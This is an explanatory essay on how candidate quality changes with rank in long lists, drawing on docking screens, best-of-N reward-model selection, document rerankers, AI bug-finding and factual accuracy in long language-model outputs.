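In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, a protein in human cells. Docking programs fit each molecule into a model of a protein and score the fit. Of the 100 molecules with the best scores, more than 98 were in the wrong tautomer. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and some of the bonds, and a molecule may fit well in a form it rarely takes. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond about rank 100,000.

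Lyu and colleagues distinguish artifacts from ordinary false positives, whose scores are somewhat too good because docking is approximate. Ordinary false positives lower the hit rate all the way down the list, whereas artifacts make the very top candidates worse than the ones that follow.

Artifacts also become more of a problem as the pool grows. If 0.001% of molecules are artifacts, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the artifacts outscore everything else, a team that can test 100 molecules would waste 10 tests on the smaller library and all 100 on the larger one. The normal model in the previous section instead predicts better candidates at every rank when the pool grows a thousandfold.

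Artifacts are hard to catch in advance because chemists usually test a scoring program on small sets of known molecules, which rarely contain any. The kind of artifact also varies from protein to protein. For the D4 dopamine receptor, the artifacts were mostly molecules bent into strained shapes, and for another receptor they were molecules with the wrong electric charges.

One warning sign appeared in the scores themselves. Each time the library grew tenfold, the scores of the best 5,000 molecules improved by about the same amount. The score of the single best molecule improved by more each time, but the researchers inspected such molecules and found that they didn't fit the protein unusually well.

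The proposed remedy is to spread the tests across ranks by dividing the top million molecules into five ranges (1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000 and 100,001 to 1,000,000) and testing 20 from each. In simulations of very large libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It would do less well if artifacts filled the first 10,000 places, because they would take up three of the five ranges and 60 of the 100 picks. The other 40 tests would still go to real candidates, whereas testing only the top 100 would include none.

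This makes sense for docking because the pool is so large. Among a billion molecules, hundreds of thousands may score well enough to have about the same chance of binding, so a chemist loses little by going down to rank 500,000. The same strategy would work badly in the pool of 1,000 candidates, where expected quality falls from 1.6 to 0.64 by rank 100. Lyu and colleagues also suggest rescoring the top molecules with a different program, whose flaws will probably be different.

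A scorer can correlate highly with quality and still give a bad candidate the top score. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the greatest loss that a scorer with a given correlation could cause. With 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing, because the scorer could still choose the worst one every time. With 1,000 candidates, only a correlation above 0.998 guarantees anything. Viola applied the method to 51 correlations from eleven papers that test robot-control programs in simulators or with other substitutes for real trials. None of them guaranteed a choice within five percentage points of the best success rate. These are worst cases, and random errors normally do much less damage. Artifacts come closer to the worst case, since a few of them barely affect the correlation but can determine which candidates people check.

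### When wrong answers have the highest scores

A similar problem occurs in best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers from a language model. The highest score never falls as the language model writes more answers, but the true quality of the chosen answer may rise at first and then fall.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores decide the contest when there are few answers, but the spread of the scores decides it when there are many, because a group with a wider spread produces more extreme scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, picking the top-scoring answer helps at first and then does harm as the number of answers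 grows.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and that the scores of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that the top-scored answer is right is then as follows.

| Answers written | Chance that the top-scored answer is right |
|---|---|
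| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | about 21% |

With 1,000 answers, the top-ranked one scores 4.6 on average and is probably wrong. The answers most likely to be right score about 1.8, near rank 160, and 69% of them are right. The lower candidates are better in this case, and a user could know this in advance from the two distributions. No amount of shrinkage toward the pool average would reveal it, because shrinkage preserves the order.

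The number of answers at which the contest turns is roughly

exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ),

or about 7 in this example. It is very sensitive to how well the reward model separates right from wrong. If the difference in means were 2 instead of 1, the turning point would be about 3,000. If right answers varied as much as wrong ones or more, there would be none, and the top-scored answer would become ever more likely to be right.

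Yano and colleagues tested this on math and programming problems, using six recent reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, so the conditions for an eventual decline are common. As the number of answers grew, accuracy fell in some cases and kept rising or leveled off in others. Gui and colleagues, described in the previous section, found such failures rare with real reward models. The two findings can both hold if the turning point is often beyond the number of answers that people generate. The turning point may also vary by problem, so an average over many problems could hide the declines.

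### Rerankers that get worse with more documents

Many search systems rank documents in two steps. A fast program called a retriever finds promising documents in the whole collection. A slower model called a reranker then processes each of them together with the query and scores it again. Engineers limit how many documents the reranker scores because it takes a lot of computation, and they have generally assumed that scoring more would improve the results.

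*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with five rerankers on eight collections of scientific, technical and business texts. Reranking fewer than 100 documents usually increased the share of relevant documents that ended up in the first ten results. Beyond 100, that share often dropped sharply, and with thousands of documents many rerankers did worse than a good retriever alone. For a query about how a compound binds to two related proteins, one reranker gave third place to a trial of an exercise program for older people, which the retriever had ranked below 3,600th.

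A small error rate is enough to cause this. Suppose a reranker gives an extremely high score to one irrelevant document in 1,000. It will usually make no such mistake among 100 documents, but it will make about ten among 10,000, enough to fill the first page of results. The retriever normally removes nearly all of these documents before reranking. Reranking more documents can still help if the retriever is weak and leaves many relevant ones far down its list. When Jacob and colleagues searched the business texts with simple keyword matching, the results kept improving as the reranker scored more documents, though reranking a few documents from a better retriever would have worked better.

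Newer rerankers seem to decline much less. MongoDB's *The Case Against LLMs as Rerankers* (2025) reports tests of the company's own reranker on 13 datasets, scoring how well the first ten results are ordered. A strong retriever alone scored 81.6%. Reranking 10 documents raised the score to 83.0%, and reranking 50 raised it to 84.4%, but it slipped slightly by 200. MongoDB sells the reranker, but it had little reason to invent that drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose language model, lowered the retriever's score to 79.5% when reranking 10 documents and 76.0% when reranking 200.

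Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, found a similar limit for a reranker that reads all the documents at once and selects a set. Answers based on its selections improved until it received about 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another, then leveled off or got slightly worse. They suggest that most of the relevant documents were already included by then, and that the long input made the model less accurate. These suggested causes differ from the rare extreme errors that Jacob and colleagues saw, and the limit appears much earlier.

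Letting a reranker reason before it scores a document doesn't solve the problem either. *The Overthinking Predicament* (2026) compared rerankers that write out their reasoning with versions that answer directly, and found that the direct versions did better. Reasoning made models that score one document at a time more likely to call any document relevant. They recognized more of the relevant documents but also accepted more irrelevant ones, which does the most harm when nearly all the candidates are irrelevant.

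## What happened when people tested candidates far down the list?

People seldom learn how good the lower part of a ranked list is, because nearly all the candidates they test come from the top. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes a typical case. The researchers searched a library of several billion molecules, kept the 100,000 with the best scores (0.003% of the library) and grouped similar ones together. They chose 31 molecules to make and test, all from the 1,000 best groups. A test like this can show that the top of the list contains hits, but not how fast the hit rate falls further down.

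Some teams have deliberately tested lower-ranked candidates. In some of these tests, the hit rate stayed level among the top-ranked candidates before falling. In others, it fell steadily or showed no trend.

### Molecules from the best scores to the worst

Most of the evidence comes from docking, which scores molecules by how well they fit a model of a protein. Classical docking calculates scores from approximate physics instead of learning them from data, so these tests are evidence about ranking in general, not AI ranking specifically.

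In 2019, chemists docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein found in the brain, to measure how the hit rate changes with the docking score. Docking scores estimate energy, so more negative scores are better. The chemists divided the scores into 12 bins, from the best down to a level where most molecules fitted unconvincingly, and tested 549 molecules, usually 35 to 40 per bin but more in the best bins. They counted a molecule as a hit if its binding constant was 10 micromolar or lower, where lower means stronger binding.

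| Docking score | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| −65 or better | 22% to 26% |
| −54 | 12% |
| −43, and the two bins below it | 0% |

Between scores of −65 and −43, the hit rate fell almost continuously. The chemists also fitted a curve for molecules that bind at least ten times as strongly, at 1 micromolar or lower. That curve levels off at 11% for the best scores. At its midpoint, it drops by 2.8 percentage points per unit of score, compared with 1.7 for all hits, so the strongest hits run out sooner than hits in general.

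Lyu and colleagues describe the same S-shaped curve for the σ2 receptor, for which chemists tested about 500 molecules across the range of scores. Both curves have a plateau, a range of good scores where a better score no longer means a higher chance of a hit. The plateau ends gradually. Lyu and colleagues put its edge at −60 for D4, but the measured hit rate starts to fall around −65. If the fitted curve is logistic, the hit rate is already down to about 20% at −60.

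Expressing a molecule's rank as a share of the library makes it easier to compare libraries of different sizes. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* for D4, σ2 and AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys antibiotics. A cutoff at about the best 1 in 100,000 gave the highest hit rate, and scoring artifacts began to appear at cutoffs stricter than the best 1 in a million.

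The best 1 in 100,000 molecules are roughly the top 1,400 in the D4 library and the top 10,000 in a library of a billion. This weakens the case for the remedy in the previous section, which spreads 100 tests over the first million ranks to avoid artifacts. If the plateau ends at rank 10,000, the remedy uses 40 of its tests on molecules below the plateau, where the hit rate is lower. It may still be worthwhile when artifacts fill the top of the list.

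### Most hits are below the plateau

The D4 chemists estimated the total number of hits in the library by multiplying the number of molecules in each score range by the hit rate there and adding the results. They got 453,000 hits, with a 95% range of 188,000 to 1,035,000. That is about 0.33% of the library, and the hit rate on the plateau is roughly 70 times higher than this base rate.

The first 1,400 molecules, with a hit rate of 24%, would contain only about 330 of those hits. Even if the plateau extended a hundred times as far down the list, it would contain about 33,000, or 7% of the total. The other hits are spread among millions of molecules with lower hit rates. A chemist can find a few dozen hits within the plateau, but would have to test far beyond it to find most of the hits in the library.

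The estimate also assumes that molecules scoring worse than −40 are never hits, which the tests can't establish. The three worst bins had no hits among 106 molecules, but if 1% of such molecules were hits, 106 tests would find none about a third of the time. Most of the library scored worse than −35, the end of the tested range, and 1% of half the library would be 690,000 hits. The worst-scoring molecules could therefore include more hits than the rest of the library, though finding each one would take about a hundred tests.

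### Is the plateau real?

The normal model used earlier for the decline in true quality predicts that the hit rate keeps rising toward the top of the list, without a plateau. With a base rate of 0.33% and a hit rate of 24% at the best 1 in 100,000, the model implies a correlation of about 0.49 between score and quality. The hit rate should then reach about 33% at the best 1 in a million.

The D4 tests showed no such rise, but they don't rule it out. The best bin held only 47 molecules, so even if its true hit rate were 33%, a measured rate of 26% or less would occur about one time in six. The plateau is more believable because it also appeared for the other two proteins. It has plausible causes too. In the analysis by Gui and colleagues, expected quality levels off when large scoring errors are somewhat more common than in a bell curve, and artifacts could hold down the hit rate at the very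 top.

In a larger test, chemists docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase and tested 1,521 of them. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that hit rates and potency improved steadily with docking score. But Mailhot and colleagues cite the same campaign as evidence of a plateau starting at about the top 1 in 250,000 molecules, or rank 6,800.

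Both descriptions can be right, because the shape people see depends on which part of the curve they sample. Tests that cover both the slope and the plateau show more hits among better-scoring candidates. Tests confined to the plateau would show no trend, and someone might wrongly conclude that the scores are useless.

A plateau can include tens of thousands of candidates. Mailhot and colleagues then turned to a library of 13.2 billion molecules, about 50,000 of which ranked in the top 1 in 250,000 by score. They filtered these, inspected candidates by eye and tested 241 from across the whole range. By a lenient threshold, 106 (44%) inhibited the enzyme, but only 24 did so at concentrations below 10 micromolar. The laboratory from the first section, which runs 50 tests a month, would need more than 80 years to test all 50,000.

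### How many tests it takes to see the curve

In the campaign with 1,521 tests, the researchers also drew smaller samples from their results to see what a study of more typical size would have found. The hit rate stabilized only when a sample included several hundred molecules, whereas most docking studies test a few dozen.

In an earlier screen of 99 million molecules against the same enzyme, chemists tested 44 molecules and found 5 hits, or 11%. With so few tested, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. The larger campaign's hit rate was about twice as high, but the true rates could differ by much more than that or hardly at all.

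The comparison also depends on what counts as a hit. Mailhot and colleagues give hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the libraries of 99 million, 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion molecules. The increase from 2% to 25% looks much larger than a doubling, but the 2% rate represents only one hit in a sample of 44 molecules.

Splitting a small sample by rank makes the problem worse. With 38 molecules in a bin and a true hit rate of 24%, the measured rate is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Neighboring bins can easily appear in the wrong order, so a small bump or dip in one of these curves is weak evidence of a real change.

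### Strong hits at modest ranks

The best single candidate may not be near the top of the list, even when the hit rate falls with rank. In the campaign with 1.7 billion molecules, the best inhibitor among the 187 top-scoring molecules tested worked at 860 nanomolar. Stopping there would have missed a better one, which worked at 460 nanomolar and ranked 391st among the tested molecules. The normal model predicts this kind of scatter.

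Other information can help identify strong hits where the score no longer does. In the D4 study, chemists inspected the 1,000 best groups of molecules and chose 124 molecules whose fit looked convincing. They took another 114 from the same ranks by score alone. Both sets had a hit rate of about 24%, but 44% of the hits chosen by eye bound at less than 1 micromolar, compared with 27% of the others.

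Mailhot and colleagues developed ChemSTEP, a search program that avoids docking a whole library. It docks a sample, finds molecules similar to the best ones, docks those, and repeats the process. To see what the program would miss, the chemists also docked all 360 million negatively charged molecules in the library, since the enzyme binds almost nothing else. They then ran the search 100 times from different starting samples.

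Molecules that ChemSTEP found early were more likely to be strong inhibitors than the high-scoring molecules as a whole. It found the most potent one, at 220 nanomolar, in round 5 of 50 on average. The chemists suggest that a molecule from a large family of high scorers is more promising than an isolated one. Such families are also easier for the search to find. If this holds for other proteins, chemists could use family size to rank the molecules on a plateau. So far, the evidence comes from one enzyme and 241 tests.

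### Did larger libraries give better candidates?

According to the normal model, enlarging a pool improves the candidates at every rank. Two studies allow a rough check.

Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 molecules that ChemSTEP had found in the library of 13.2 billion with the 187 top-scoring molecules among those tested from the library of 1.7 billion. The set from the larger library included 27 inhibitors that worked below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 in the set from the smaller one. The comparison is fairly convincing because the same group used the same docking program both times. It may understate the difference, since the first set came from across the plateau and the second from the top scores.

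In the second study, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) docked libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against a receptor involved in immune responses. The overall hit rate was about 17% for both, with 6 hits among 34 molecules from the small library and 49 among 290 from the large one. Within the large screen, hit rates rose as scores improved, and the large library did better than the small one among high-scoring molecules.

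Although the hit rates were equal, the strongest binder from the large library bound more than 14 times as tightly as the best one from the small library. Several of the large library's hits also affected the receptor's activity at very low concentrations, while none of the small library's hits had a measurable effect. Only 34 molecules from the small library were tested, so the equal hit rates are weak evidence that library size doesn't matter.

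### A test in which one ranking worked and another didn't

In an older test, the result depended on the scoring method. *A Teach-Discover-Treat Application of ZincPharmer* (Koes, Pabon and colleagues, 2015) describes an entry in a competition to find molecules that block an enzyme the malaria parasite needs. The team filtered a commercial collection down to 44,809 molecules and scored them with both the standard method of the docking program AutoDock Vina and a custom method they had tuned to predict binding strength. They submitted the top 1,000 from each ranking, and the organizers chose 167 to test, mostly at random.

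Under the Vina ranking, 15 of the 30 best-ranked molecules tested were active, compared with 7 of the 30 lowest-ranked. Under the custom ranking, the better-ranked molecules were no more likely to be active than the others. Neither score correlated significantly with how strongly the molecules bound.

The difference between the methods could be due to chance. If the Vina ranking were worthless, a gap of at least 15 to 7 in either direction would still appear in about 6% of such tests. The tests also covered a narrow range of ranks, since even the lowest-ranked molecules tested were in the top 1,000 of 44,809. A scoring method can be good at removing the worst 98% of a pool but show little or no trend within the remaining 2%. Finding out whether the custom scores were useful at all would have required testing molecules from the rest of the pool as well.

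### Answers that a language model wrote

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) tested whether answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct, as its search policy assumes. Small language models from 2024 wrote 512 answers to each of a set of programming and math problems, and reward models ranked each problem's answers. Because a computer could easily check the answers, the researchers checked all of them instead of a sample, testing programs against hidden tests and comparing math answers with the published solutions. For each rank, they calculated the share of problems on which the answer at that rank was correct.

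On average, answer quality fell further down the list for both the 83 programming problems and the 27 math problems. The top-ranked program was several times as likely to be correct as a random one. The averages showed no sign that the very highest scores went to worse answers, a problem seen in some best-of-N experiments, although 512 answers may be too few for it to appear.

Results varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. For each problem, Dughmi and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance would be 0.5 if the ranking were no better than random.

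| | Programming | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 83 | 27 |
| Average chance that the correct answer scores higher | 0.865 | 0.597 |
| Middle half of problems | 0.779 to 0.980 | 0.443 to 0.785 |
| Problems with a ranking better than chance | 96% | 70% |

On about 8 of the 27 math problems, the ranking was no better than chance or was backwards. For at least a quarter of them, a wrong answer usually outscored a correct one, so a user would have done better to start from the bottom of the list. The average curve still falls because the ranking worked well enough on the other problems. A user with one math problem can't tell from that curve whether the ranking works for that problem.

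The weaker math ranking also made people check further down the list. Suppose someone knew in advance how many answers to write and how many to check to reach a correct one with the least total effort, where checking an answer takes ten times as much effort as writing and scoring one. They would have needed to check an average of about 9 out of 92 answers for programming and 46 out of 141 for math. Some of this difference may come from how rare correct answers were, rather than from the quality of the ranking.

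The curves also leave out every problem for which none of the 512 answers was correct, which removed 33 of the 60 math problems and 246 of the 329 programming problems. If the programming curve included the omitted problems, it would have the same shape but only about a quarter of the height. Someone working through a real list doesn't know whether it contains a correct answer, so their chances at each rank are closer to the lower curve.

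### Wider searches for software bugs

Studies of AI bug-finding usually report totals for a whole search, which show what a wider search costs but not how many real bugs turn up at each rank. In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) looked for logic vulnerabilities, where the code runs as written but lets someone do something they shouldn't. In one example, a user with read-only access could change a setting and make a service unavailable. They tested 35 real software projects, each with a known logic vulnerability.

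Antaeus first has a language model rank the functions (named blocks of code) in a project. It keeps about 1 in 31 and examines each in detail, together with information about the rest of the project. The researchers compared it with AI agents that explored the code freely, with or without Antaeus's ranking.

With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of the 35 vulnerabilities and made 1,732 false reports. An agent using the newer Opus 4.8 found 7 and made 240 false reports. Antaeus, which searched more widely, made about 87 false reports for each vulnerability it found, compared with about 34 for the other agent.

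However, these figures count vulnerabilities and false reports differently. The researchers ran each system three times and counted a vulnerability as found if it appeared in any run, but averaged the false reports over the runs. The table also gives the average number of vulnerabilities found per run, calculated from the results for each project.

| Search | Found in any of three runs | Found per run | False reports per run | False reports per vulnerability found, in one run |
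|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 100 |
| Agent, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 176 |
| Agent with the ranking, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 | 167 |
| Agent, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 60 |
| Agent with the ranking, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 | 163 |

On this basis, the narrow Opus 4.8 search still has the best yield, but its advantage over Antaeus shrinks from about two and a half times to less than two. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false report, finding each vulnerability takes about 10 hours of reading with the Opus 4.8 search and 17 hours with Antaeus, but Antaeus finds more than four times as many vulnerabilities.

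Comparisons between searches that used the same model had mixed results. With Opus 4.7, Antaeus searched more widely than the unaided agent and had a better yield, so a wider search isn't necessarily less efficient. When that agent was given the ranking, it reported much more and found nearly three times as many vulnerabilities per run, at about the same yield. With Opus 4.8, the agent made more than twice as many false reports when it had the ranking, and it found slightly fewer vulnerabilities per run (3.7 instead of 4.0). It found more over three runs only because different runs found different vulnerabilities. These numbers are small, and the per-run difference with Opus 4.8 could easily be chance.

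Antaeus also found 20 vulnerabilities when the researchers ran it with Opus 4.8, so the difference between models probably doesn't explain why it found so many more. Its ranking kept all the functions with known vulnerabilities, so the 15 it missed were lost later, when the model examined those functions.

Some of the reports counted as false may also be real vulnerabilities. Armillotta and colleagues counted every report as false unless it matched the one known vulnerability in that project, and nobody knows how many others the code contains. This uncertainty affects the widest search most, since it produced the most reports. Its true yield could therefore be better than 1 in 100, but finding out by how much would require checking the other 1,700 reports.

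## Do a language model's own suggestions get worse as it makes more of them?

They often do, either because later suggestions are less accurate or because they repeat earlier ones. When someone asks a language model for a long list of facts or ideas, the model produces and orders the candidates, usually without scoring them. The pool consists of all the facts or ideas the model can produce, and nobody can count them in advance. Each new item in a list has to add something to the earlier ones, whereas in best-of-N sampling the model writes each answer separately, so the hundredth is as good on average as the first.

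### Facts about one subject

For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial AI systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. For all three systems, facts near the end were more often unsupported than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that the systems begin with what their training data mentions most, such as a person's nationality and profession, and that early errors may also lead to later ones. The training data explanation fits another of their results, that Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's facts about the people mentioned most often in such data, but only 16% of its facts about those mentioned least.

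In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same 183 names but controlled the length. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and about 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

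These figures are averages over whole texts, so they understate the decline, as precision at k does. If a 500-word biography contains the same facts as a 100-word one plus four times as many new ones, about 89.5% of the new facts are supported. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 90% for the second hundred words and 89% for the three hundred after that, so nearly all of the drop comes early. Results by sentence show the same pattern, with 97.1% of facts supported in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. GPT-4o seems to have had a few facts about each person that it could state very reliably and many more that it could state fairly reliably.

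The true decline may be smaller than the measured one. An automatic checker looked for each fact on a Wikipedia page and, if that failed, in the results of one Google search. It agreed with human annotators 89% of the time. Later facts are probably more obscure, so the checker may more often fail to find support for true ones.

*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports a steeper decline in image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. In a caption's first claim, 4.1% of the objects mentioned weren't in the picture, compared with 17.9% from the fourth claim on. The model may describe the most obvious objects first and then run out of ones it can identify reliably. Later claims may also depend more on the words already written and less on the image, as earlier studies suggested.

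### What causes the decline in biographies?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations.

To test whether errors spread, they altered the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The change barely affected the accuracy of the rest. In ordinary biographies, an unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported too, but didn't affect the facts after that.

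To test whether a text's length itself reduces accuracy, researchers asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section of varying length on another topic. The career section was about equally accurate however long the earlier section was.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, separately, 400 words about their career. In the other, it wrote two biographies with 200 words on each topic, one starting with early life and the other with career. Both conditions produced 800 words, half on each topic, but only the first made the model cover a single topic in depth.

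| Change | Supported facts before | Supported facts after |
|---|---|---|
| False first sentence (accuracy of all later sentences) | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Career section follows about 400 words on early life, not 100 | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Career section follows about 450 words on personal life, not 150 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| 400 words at a time on early life or career, not 200 | 88.3% | 86.0% |
| 400 words at a time on early life or personal life, not 200 | 85.4% | 82.5% |

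Writing more on one topic was the only thing that made a clear difference. For early life and career, the first 200 words on a topic were 88% supported, and the second 200 were about 84% supported, as estimated by subtraction.

This is good evidence for exhaustion, but it is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see which facts the model had left. A model that has to fill 400 words may start guessing before its reliable facts run out. The test of whether errors spread was also fairly mild, because a wrong birth date contradicts few later facts, whereas a wrong profession could lead to errors throughout a biography.

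All these results come from GPT-4o. A search found no repeat of the length experiment on 2026 models, so the size of the decline in current models is unknown. A model that knows more, or that looks facts up, might not show a decline until much later in its list.

### When a long answer causes errors

Newer models do lose accuracy over long answers in other tasks, even when they can't run out of facts to recall. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long answers that a computer could check exactly, such as multiplying matrices. Models were more accurate early in their answers than later.

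One task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and vice versa). The last letter is as easy to replace as the first, yet the models got only 37.8% of the letters right on average. The low score is partly due to the scoring method, which compares letters by position, so a model that skips one letter can have most of the later ones marked wrong.

The researchers then edited the models' partial answers to this task and had them write a later letter again. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones reduced accuracy more than correcting wrong letters improved it. Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, independently of earlier errors, but nearly all of that drop had occurred by about the 67th letter. So errors spread in this task and length matters, unlike in the biographies. A model copying a sequence probably relies on its earlier output to keep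 its place, whereas the next fact in a biography seldom depends on the previous one.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on requests that each asked for five specific facts about one topic. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The user chose the facts, so the models couldn't start with the ones they knew best, and running out of familiar facts doesn't explain this decline well. But the facts requested first may have been easier. Nearly all the models did better when they got each question separately, so combining questions does some harm. Comparing accuracy on the separate questions by position would show how much of the decline remains when the questions aren't combined.

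Correct and incorrect answers also came in runs. After four correct answers, the models got the next one right 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. Errors may cause more errors, but runs would also appear if the models knew some topics better than others. Half of the topics came from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones.

### Running out of new ideas

A valid idea is useless if the model has already suggested it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HypoSpace*, using puzzles that have many valid solutions, all of which a computer can list. In one, the model sees which variables change when someone disturbs another variable, and proposes a network of causes that would explain the changes. In another, the model sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes a three-dimensional structure that fits the view.

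The researchers asked the model for as many hypotheses as there were valid ones and included its earlier proposals in the input. They recorded how many proposals were valid, how many were distinct, and what share of all the valid hypotheses the model found. They call this share recovery, which is the same as recall. The table gives recovery for three leading models from 2025.

| Model | Causes, smaller puzzles | Causes, 160 valid hypotheses | Blocks, 27 valid hypotheses | Blocks, 125 valid hypotheses |
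|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 71% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% | 95% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 79% |

In the larger puzzles, every proposal was valid, so the models missed hypotheses only because they repeated themselves. A program that made 160 random picks from 160 valid hypotheses, without tracking them, would find about 63% of the hypotheses. Most of the results are better than that, but not by much, considering that the models could have checked their earlier proposals.

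Repetition is much worse if a model strongly prefers some ideas. If each suggestion is an independent draw from M valid ideas, and idea h has probability p(h), the expected recall after N suggestions is

(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N],

where the sum covers all M ideas. Each term is the chance that the idea has come up at least once. Suppose there are 100 valid ideas. The model has ten favorites, each with a probability of 9%, and the other 90 share the remaining 10%. After 100 suggestions, it has produced only about 19 different ideas, and after 1,000 about 70. The chance that the next suggestion is new falls from 100% at the start to about 9% after the first hundred. Every suggestion would still pass verification, so a hit rate that counted repeats would stay at 100%.

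In a harder puzzle, models had to write logical expressions to explain genetic observations, and many of their proposals were invalid as well as repetitive. GPT-5 found 48% of the valid expressions at the hardest level. Changing the randomness settings didn't consistently help, and neither did asking for three times as many proposals, which changed the share of valid expressions found by +1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, −1.4 for GPT-4o and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Making more proposals in a run can't reduce the number of valid expressions already found, so the decreases probably reflect differences between runs.

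A model that starts repeating itself may still be able to produce new ideas with a different prompt, however. In one comparison, seven models found none of the valid expressions with more than three logical operators. When the researchers asked for expressions with a specific number of operators, four of the seven found some, and Grok-4 found 17%. This left fewer attempts for simple expressions, and total recall rose for four models but fell for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

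### Later rounds of an agent's search

An AI agent that researches a question usually searches several times, basing each new query on what it has found. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied one such agent on 200 research questions in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026). The agent averaged four or five rounds of searching per question. In each round, a reranker selected documents from Google's results, and a language model then scored the selection on nine criteria, including relevance, completeness and lack of repetition.

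The overall score fell between the first round and the last for nine of the ten rerankers. Relevance fell for all ten.

| Method | Overall, first round | Overall, last round | Relevance, first round | Relevance, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results without a reranker | 35.2 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| RankLlama | 35.4 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 20.7 |
| Setwise | 38.1 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 |
| ReasonRank | 36.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
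| SetR | 34.3 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 24.6 |

SetR's overall score stayed level only because its documents contradicted and repeated each other less, which made up for their lower relevance. The decline also wasn't steady. For five of the ten rerankers, the average score over all rounds was lower than both the first-round and last-round scores, so at least one middle round must have been worse than the last.

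Jiang and colleagues argue that results declined because early rounds collect broad information, while later ones try to fill specific gaps, for which there are fewer good documents. They don't think the rerankers got worse. Results also declined without a reranker, which supports their view.

The scoring probably exaggerates the decline, because even in the last round the criteria come from the original question and its reference answer. If the original question is about treating a disease and the agent's last query is about one drug's dose for children, a document that answers the query perfectly may still have low relevance to the original question.

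Later rounds were still useful. Without a reranker, the documents from the first round scored 14.8 for completeness, while those from all rounds together scored 22.3. That gain matters when deciding whether to search again, but a falling score per round can hide it.

### Has the supply run out, or has the question become harder?

In the biography experiment, the topic stayed the same while the model had to say more about it, so a decline could show that it was running out of reliable facts. In the agent's search, the question changed. Google can normally return a document again for a later query, so the earlier rounds hadn't used up the supply. To measure how quickly good documents run out for one question, the researchers would have to keep the query the same and go further down its results.

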